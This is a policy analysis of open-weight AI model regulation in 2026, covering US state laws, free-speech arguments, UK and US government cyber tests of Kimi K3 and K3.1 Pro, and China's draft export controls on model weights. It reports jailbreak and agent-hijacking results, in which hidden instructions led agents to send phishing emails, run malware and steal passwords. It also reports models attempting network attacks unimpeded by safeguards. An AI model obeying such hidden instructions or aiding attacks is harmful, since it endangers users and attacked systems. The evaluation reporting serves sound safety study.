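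Many open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with too little compute for any of the three state laws to apply. Crowell reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover more open models over time, unless developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute.

### Whether weights are speech

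Any American law that stops a developer from publishing weights will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The challenger has to show that publishing weights is speech, that the government is restricting it as speech, and that the restriction fails the test that courts apply.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the first premise unsettled. In its favour, weights are information, researchers publish and study them, and the Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as speech. Against it, training sets the weights, which can number several hundred billion, and people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. They download them mainly to run the model.

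Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code can be expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The panel found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not provide for prompt court review. But the judges limited their ruling to source code, and the full court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the courts never settled the question.

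In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserves protection but said the government could regulate what the code does if the regulation met a moderately demanding test. A third court applied that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted the program's function.

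These cases give open-weight developers a weaker argument than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. *Bernstein*, the strongest ruling for publishers, has no binding force, and it relied on people being able to read source code. Weights are closer to the machine-readable form of a program, which the judges did not rule on. Even if weights are speech, a rule based on whether a model can help build a weapon targets what the model can do, much as the law in *Corley* targeted what a program could do. A rule that singled out models for their political answers would be much harder to defend.

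The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. But Americans have a right to receive information from them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. One of the items at issue was a copy of the *Peking Review*. If model weights count as speech, an American who wanted to download a Chinese model could rely on that case.

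### A licensing system that could survive

Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether the amendment covers weights. Including them is sensible for a government that wants the system to last, because a court might otherwise strike it down after companies had spent years adapting to it.

The usual legal model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It requires a censor to decide within a short, fixed period, and then either issue the licence or go to court. The censor must also prove that the restriction is justified, and the court must rule quickly. To license the release of model weights, Congress could define the dangerous capabilities in law, let an agency set measurable thresholds for them, and require the agency to give written reasons for a refusal. Judges could examine classified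 test results in private. The agency should also have to consider milder measures, such as delaying the release of the weights while the developer offers the model through a monitored service.

Licensing laws often treat an agency's silence as approval after a deadline passes. Under such a rule, an overworked agency could accidentally let a dangerous model's weights be released, which can't be undone. Congress could instead require the agency to ask a court for a temporary order before the deadline, and require the developer to keep the weights private until the judge rules on that request. The developer would get a prompt hearing, and the government would have to defend its evidence, which the Commerce Department never did when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

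## How two governments judged the release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, it could still have decided to keep them private. During that time, American and British officials tested the model's hacking ability and published their first findings on 23 July. They had no power to stop the release, unlike the Chinese government, which allowed it.

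### What Moonshot released and disclosed

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and accepts text, images and video. Moonshot built it for long programming and research tasks that need little supervision. Its training would have reached the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if Moonshot had used about 160 trillion tokens, so one of the most capable models that anyone can download may fall outside all three laws.

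K3 came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It was the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on the websites the models build. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives results on 45 benchmarks. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), K3 scored 93.5%, between Fable 5's 92.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.1%. It trailed Fable 5 on some harder tests. Without tools, it scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with Fable 5's 53.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, K3 scored 58.3% and Fable 5 scored 66.1%.

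The card contains no results from safety tests. The closest thing is a footnote on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks. Moonshot counted how often competing models declined them but gave no figure for K3. Out of 80 tasks, Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback model, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three.

Moonshot filters requests on its own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared that version with the official weights running on another company's machines without such a filter. Customers could soon choose between the two. Willison (2026) reported that when the weights came out on 27 July, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price.

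### The joint test of K3's hacking ability

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) consists mostly of two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches: triggering the flaw and crashing the program, then reading and changing the program's memory, then taking over its execution, and finally running any code the attacker chooses.

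K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The difference was clearest at the final stage, which K3 never reached and the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way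 in.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. The scores therefore measure hacking ability rather than how much help each model would give a criminal with an ordinary account. K3 might rank higher on that second measure than its scores suggest.

The testers called their results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their tests. K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models. The testers did not name the American models in the comparison, so it is hard for outsiders to express the gap in months. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target. Nobody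 had fine-tuned K3 for hacking, although anyone could once the weights were released.

### CAISI's earlier evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI had already evaluated several Chinese open-weight models against American ones. Its tests changed from one evaluation to the next, so the rows below do not form a trend.

| Model and date of testing or report | Capability | Resistance to misuse | Political bias |
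|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | Four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 40% on the hacking test Cybench; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | – | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
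| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind; 32% on a hacking test where GPT-5.5 scored 71% | – | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench; leading US models averaged 76% | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking | – |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's refusals. In 2025 CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Hijacking endangers the person using the model, so the result is useful to a company choosing a model even though the weights have long been public.

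The political results depend heavily on language. In Chinese, CAISI found K2 Thinking about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It found K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluation in English alone would have missed most of the bias.

Readers have some reason to be cautious about CAISI's findings, because it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". That year CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. But it has also published findings that favour a Chinese model: in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

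The eight-month figure for V4 Pro comes from a method developed for school examinations. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI then looked for a leading American model that had been about as capable as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

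### Why the scores disagree

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Both organisations may have reported their estimates honestly, because they chose different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results, and two of them used unpublished questions. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, so the gap is unlikely to have come from a mistake in how CAISI ran the model.

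Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that K3 has a similar weakness, and that Moonshot may have tuned it to well-known benchmarks at some expense to its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's experience with V4 Pro makes his suspicion reasonable.

Distillation may be another factor. American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's poor results on exploits. If so, the reason may be that closed models block most requests to write exploits, so their answers contain little for another developer to copy.

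Refusals also affect comparisons between products. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects. It disclosed that Fable 5 had switched to its fallback model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. The comparison is a fair measure of what a paying customer gets. UK AISI and CAISI removed the safeguards to measure the models' most dangerous capabilities, and the same closed models came out further ahead.

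Assessments differed most on GLM-5.2. The Next Web reported that SaferAI had judged its capabilities to be only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's best models. Some people who used it to look for software flaws rated it above Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had found it level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

Part of the explanation is that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so a model can score low on it and still be very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's own tests in June also suggested this, since Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7 identified the vulnerabilities that had got Fable 5 into trouble. Task length also matters. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, which a researcher who asks it to check one piece of code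 at a time would not see.

The testers' choices may explain some of the rest. AISI acknowledged in July that it had not adapted its set-up to the open-weight models it tested and had probably underestimated them slightly. Moonshot ran K3 in its own programming tool on most coding tests, whereas CAISI had tested V4 Pro and its American rivals in the same standard tool. A common set-up makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker will use whatever works best. A token limit can also lower the score of a model that needs many tokens to reach the right answer. These effects could account for part of K3's gap on The Last Ones, but they are less likely to explain why it failed to take full control with any of 41 flaws when the best models did so with about half.

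### What an evaluation can still change

The assessment of K3 came out four days before Moonshot released the weights. If the testers had found that K3 matched the best closed models, they could have warned software companies and asked Moonshot to wait. But they had no authority over Moonshot, and their actual findings gave it little reason to delay.

An evaluation done after a model is published can still help defenders decide how urgently to repair their systems, and help companies and public bodies decide which models to buy. It also updates the baseline for judging the next release.

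The evaluation of K3's successor was published too late to influence the model's release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks. In June, the US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, but by November anyone could download a model that attacked these networks about as well.

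Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. There were too few attempts for these differences to show that the Chinese model is better. Neither model could break into the most difficult network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

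As in the July tests, no human defenders were trying to stop the attacks, so the results do not show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-protected company. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, within the gap of four to seven months that UK AISI had estimated in the summer. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while the abilities available to everyone had increased. For defenders, that increase matters more than the size of the gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

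### Xi's speech and its readings

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch. He urged his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that remains secure and controllable. The next day the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3 approvingly as close to the world's leading closed models.

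Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, took the speech as a commitment to openness. She pointed out on the Trivium China Podcast that Chinese leaders often list principles in order of priority, and that Xi put open source first. She also saw a strong commercial reason for openness. Companies around the world want cheap AI that they can control themselves, and Chinese developers have few serious competitors in supplying it. A permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad.

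Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Xi's second point, on security and controllability, also has precedents. In 2014 he said that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development, and the Interim Measures on generative AI also give the two equal emphasis. On this view, Xi was restating two long-standing goals, and the speech settles very little about any particular model.

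Webster's reading fits the text better, because a principle that officials have repeated since 2017 is weak evidence of a new decision about model weights. But he and Schaefer disagree less than they first seem to. She also expected much stricter regulation, and MOFCOM was reportedly already discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. She guessed that the government would separate the launch of a model from the release of its weights. Users could use a new model online immediately, but the developer would need to pass a security assessment or obtain a licence before publishing the weights. The government could then keep open source as its first principle and still decide which models could be released openly.

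### Which risks might change Beijing's mind

Webster argues that the government could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, so it must have considered the risks acceptable. He then asks which risks could change that judgement.

He doubts that political dissent will, although outsiders often suggest that open models could help opponents of the Communist Party organise. A dissident with a capable model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor what they post. Developers also train some political restrictions into the models, and the hardware to run the largest ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars.

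The last two points are weaker than the first. Researchers have removed much of R1's censorship by fine-tuning the model, and smaller models keep improving. The first point, about platforms, holds however good or uncensored a model is, because neither quality makes its user anonymous.

Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger, though the risk of them was evidently not yet enough in August. He pointed to the joint assessment, which had just put the best Chinese models well behind the leading American ones. If Chinese officials accept AISI's findings on K3.1 Pro, which came less than five months later, they can no longer assume that Chinese open models are too weak to matter.

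Schaefer described two ways this could hurt China. Somebody might use a Chinese model to attack Chinese infrastructure, or foreign governments might blame China for releasing a model used to attack another country. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy at the University of California San Diego, made a similar prediction a week before K3 appeared. He told Shen (2026) that China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models approach the abilities of Mythos.

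The third risk is loss of control. Xi ended his speech by calling for better measures to guard against it. Webster agrees with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from acting against its operators, but thinks it includes that too. Schaefer used "controllability" differently, to mean the state's ability to keep foreign companies from extracting valuable technology from Chinese models.

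These meanings of "controllable" require different rules, though an official call for "controllable" AI could justify either. To prevent a model from escaping human control, officials would need to test its behaviour before release, including with its safeguards removed. If they instead wanted to keep the technology in the country, they would need to require an export licence, which they might refuse even for a safe model.

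### Safety testing before release in China

China requires a safety assessment for Moonshot's public chatbot but probably not for publishing K3's weights. The assessment does not test whether a model can break into a network.

Testing for more dangerous abilities is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that included trying to provoke harmful behaviour in their own models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested Chinese and foreign models for risks that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It compared the results with a "yellow line", which served as an early warning, and a "red line", which marked an intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and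 chemical risks. Those findings are now too old to be of much use in judging K3.

Some developers have recently done more, including Z.ai with its trial period for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek with its new release policy. But DeepSeek still sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro came out seven months after CAISI tested the same model, so it could inform users but not the decision to release the model.

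The lack of a required test also weakens Webster's inference about Beijing's judgement. Officials may have examined K3 and found the risk acceptable, but no rule obliged any agency to examine it. Officials took no action in July, and they would also have taken none if they had never examined the model.

Schaefer's two-step release would close that gap without changing much about what developers already do, since Moonshot voluntarily waited eleven days with K3 and longer with K3.1 Pro. But eleven days would probably be too short for a serious assessment. UK AISI and CAISI reported only two cyber tests of K3 and none of its ability to help with biological weapons.

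## China's export rules for model weights

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding the country's largest and best-performing AI models to its list of restricted exports. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence before publishing such a model's weights, although the ministries plan to grant it almost automatically. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register listed exports in advance. CAC's service rules barely cover publishing weights, so these export rules are the first in China to cover it clearly.

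### The summer consultations

Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu).

According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two participants told reporters that MOFCOM asked the companies about limiting the transfer of important training data abroad and foreign users' ability to download model weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. The participants also said that regulators wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung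 and Wang, 2026) reports that officials at the same meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

A limit on downloads would have affected the three companies differently. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so the limit would have had little effect on it. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service, and Chinese media reported in January that its engineers wanted to release weights in full while its managers cared more about API revenue. Z.ai depends most on openness. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in 2025 that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API".

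Legal scholars had already suggested how such controls might work. In May the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only file information with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
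- Technology central to national security would generally stay closed, with narrow exceptions.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, whereas Chen's middle tier leaves that question to the security assessment.

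A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with a large model, and that the United States, the only country with enough, already has stronger models. This argument is weak when applied to crime, because an attacker can rent the hardware.

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported in July that China could include the measures in the next revision of its export catalogue. China added them three months later, in a milder form than the talks had suggested.

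### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's catalogue of controlled technologies classes each one as prohibited, meaning nobody may export it, or restricted, meaning exporters need a licence. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. The October draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Fourteen of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

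MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) invites public comments on the draft until 15 November. It also requires exporters to register from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect. No final catalogue had appeared by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The thresholds and licence rules described below have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final version.

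Exporters must register before they do any of the following with a listed technology, and the duty also covers exports that they had started but not finished by 16 October:

1. transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
2. license technology from mainland China for use abroad;
3. let a foreign person or company become the owner or controller of whoever holds the technology;
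4. export it in some other way that MOFCOM has told them to register.

The third trigger matches the summer's concern about foreign acquisitions, because whoever buys a start-up gets its technology even if the start-up sends no files anywhere.

None of the triggers mentions publishing weights. The second comes closest, because weights normally come with a licence that users abroad can accept. But the registration form is better suited to a private sale, with fields for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face charges nothing and does not know who will download them or where.

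Registration is a much weaker control than licensing. MOFCOM's spokesperson explained on the day of the announcement that exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. The announcement sets no waiting period and requires no safety test. Registration mainly gives the ministry a record of what companies plan to export.

### Which models would need a licence

Token Runner sets out the draft's annex item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

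- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American Diffusion Rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "world-leading level", which the annex defines as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first two conditions measure size, and developers can check them fairly easily. Regulators can check only the parameter count from a published file. The third condition covers models that perform well despite their modest size, which a compute threshold alone would miss.

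The ranking also has the disadvantage that a model's place depends on its competitors. A Chinese model in fifth place would drop out of the top ten if American companies released six better ones, although it would be just as useful to an attacker as before. NTIA's marginal-risk test has a similar flaw, because its baseline moves too. The two size conditions, by contrast, will cover more models as developers train bigger ones, unless the ministries raise the thresholds. The ministries have promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

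The annex leaves some practical questions about the ranking unanswered. Public evaluations often rank the same model differently. Kimi K3 came fourth on one and first on another. Outsiders also can't rank a model until it is available. Moonshot opened K3 to users eleven days before publishing the weights, which left time for the first results. A developer that published the weights on the first day would have to estimate the model's rank from its own tests.

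The draft would separately control exports based on a model's training data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to "core data", which concerns national security, the foundations of the economy, major aspects of people's welfare or major public interests. It gives less protection to "important data", a wider class. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and then offered as a service. It would restrict models trained on important data whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

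A small model that a ministry has trained on secret infrastructure records might therefore never leave China, even if it performs poorly on every public test, since users could extract the records from it. To enforce the rule, officials would have to inspect the developer's documentation or rely on its word, because the weights do not show what data the model was trained on.

Other items in the draft concern particular uses. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. It would also prohibit exports of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would restrict exports of advanced agents, for which the annex's thresholds include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60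 agents at once and using at least 200 tools.

GLM-5.3 can turn a security fix into a working exploit, so someone could argue that the hacking items cover its weights as malicious-code technology. If officials agreed, no developer could legally publish a model of that kind. The more natural reading is that the items cover specialised tools and methods, because the draft has separate entries for large models. But the spokesperson's answers include no test for when a general model's hacking ability would bring it under the ban. The ministries would need one to apply the ban consistently.

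### Easier to publish than to sell

The treatment of a restricted model depends on whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. The results below are based on the spokesperson's answers.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
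| Puts a light version on users' devices | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

For an ordinary licence, China's technology export regulations give the ministries up to 30 working days to review the technology, and the exporter must then submit the signed contract for a second check. The spokesperson said that with an automatic licence, companies would basically be able to export as soon as they reported the export.

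New open releases would thus need a licence, although official summaries make this easy to miss. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) mentions that AI technology already in the public domain is exempt, but not that new releases would go through automatic licensing. An automatic licence differs little from an exemption today, since it should arrive almost at once. The distinction would matter much more if the ministries replaced automatic licences with ordinary ones, because every developer of a restricted model would already have to apply before publishing.

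The rules would also make it easier to publish a model's weights than to supply them to a single foreign customer. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers. The developer would need a licence to install private weights there. But the developer could instead publish the weights under an automatic licence, which would make the model public technology that the bank could download. The American Diffusion Rule had a similar gap for published weights. China's gap looks deliberate, since the ministry lists support for open source as one of its aims, but it means the licence requirement for private installations cannot reliably keep a model away from anyone.

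The lenient treatment of open releases would not apply to a prohibited model, because licences of any kind are available only for restricted technology. A company that had trained a model on core data therefore could not publish its weights. The exemption for API access would not clearly protect the company either, because the spokesperson applied it to services that use *restricted* models.

### Three models under the draft

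**Kimi K3.** K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would be enough to restrict it. It also ranked in the top ten on at least one widely used index. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, almost three months before the announcement, so the controls do not apply to it. Anyone can keep downloading, copying and adapting K3, and Moonshot does not need a licence for copies that already exist.

Moonshot might still need an export licence for related technology that it has not published, such as its training methods or an improved version of K3 built for a single foreign client. The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-sourcing, but it does not specify whether this covers models like K3, whose licence sets conditions for large companies that sell access to the model. The exclusion probably applies, since K3's weights are available to everyone.

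**A new model of the same size.** Suppose Moonshot finishes another model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The parameter count would again be enough to make it restricted, even if it came fiftieth in every ranking and fell below the compute threshold. The model would be unlikely to reach that threshold if only 104 billion parameters were active at a time, as in K3.

Moonshot could offer the model to foreign users through its API without an export licence. While the temporary rules apply, it should register before publishing the weights. Under the draft catalogue, it would instead apply for an automatic licence. Anyone could then download the weights, and later copies would be outside the controls. If Moonshot had used core data in training, the export ban would prevent it from publishing the weights.

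**An efficient model.** The last example has 60 billion active parameters and a total of, say, one trillion. Its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is

6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a seventh of the threshold, and the parameter count is half the limit. Unless the developer trained the model on controlled data, it would need a licence only if the model ranked in the global top ten when it published the weights. A developer whose model ranked ninth would need a licence, but if it waited a month and the model fell to eleventh, it could publish without one.

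As long as open releases qualify for automatic licences, a developer would gain almost nothing by waiting to release a model. But if the ministries began to refuse or delay licences, developers would have a reason to hold back models that narrowly made the top ten, or to argue about which evaluations count. A threshold based on a fixed level of ability, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network, would avoid this problem.

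### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Two companies completed the new procedure within a week. On the evening of 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, as 东方财富网's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports. The evidence for DeepSeek's registration is weaker because it comes only from the CCTV-linked account. Stan notes that neither company had immediately answered Reuters' questions.

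English reports presented this as clearance to take models abroad. In Stan's translation of the post, the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to "completed registration, and completed open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad". This describes steps the companies took and does not mention official approval. It better fits Announcement No. 48, which asks companies to register and does not create a permit.

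MiniMax's notice covers some models it had recently released and some it expected to release. A developer can therefore register a model before releasing it, and perhaps before it has finished testing it. Early registration is convenient for MiniMax but limits what the ministry can learn about the model's risks. MiniMax also treated open release as something it had to register, which supports the broader reading of the licensing trigger.

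The registrations reassured parts of the industry. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), an analyst at a large brokerage said that the route abroad for general-purpose open models had become clearer, and that many foreign customers had been waiting to see how the rules would affect Chinese suppliers. The founder of an AI start-up said that smaller companies had been cautious because they had to guess what was allowed. But these registrations were an easy test of the system, and a model that officials had some reason to stop would be a more informative one.

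Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by late September, before the duty to register began. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the duty was in force and the comment period was still open. It was the most capable open-weight model available at the time, so the rules had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing leading open-weight models.

### A filter for dangerous models?

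The ministry justifies the controls on security grounds. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use the listed hacking technology against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said the rules would help keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, give another reason, which is to prevent core technology from leaving the country.

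The bans on core-data models and malicious-code technology fit the security explanation well, but the conditions for restricting large models fit it less well. Those conditions are based on size and rank, so they can cover a model that refuses every dangerous request and miss a smaller one that is very good at hacking. More importantly, an automatic licence involves no test. Chen's proposal would have required a security assessment for frontier technology, and Kendra Schaefer had expected either an assessment or a licence. The ministries chose a licence and made it nearly automatic for open releases, even though these are the only kind of export that nobody can reverse.

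A record of planned exports still has some security value. If China suffered an attack involving one of its own models, the ministries would know which companies had planned to publish weights and could quickly tighten the licence. The draft could therefore serve as the basis for a security filter, though it does not yet work as one.

### Leverage over Washington?

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. On this view, Beijing wants something it can offer or withhold in negotiations, much as the United States does with advanced chips. The ministry denies that the revision targets any country.

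The ministries set a precedent in August 2020, when they added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The addition gave Beijing a say over any sale that included the algorithm. The new draft also favors friendly governments. MOFCOM's spokesperson promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body that 29 countries founded in July.

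Open weights are a poor bargaining tool. A developer cannot publish a model openly and keep it from Americans, so Beijing would have to withhold it from everyone. American companies that build on Chinese models would lose future versions but keep the ones they had, while Chinese developers would lose users everywhere. The draft gives Beijing more leverage over technology with an identifiable buyer, such as a private installation, the sale of a start-up or a solar factory. Open releases also get automatic licences, which are hard to explain if the main purpose of the model rules was to put pressure on Washington.

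### A first step towards closing?

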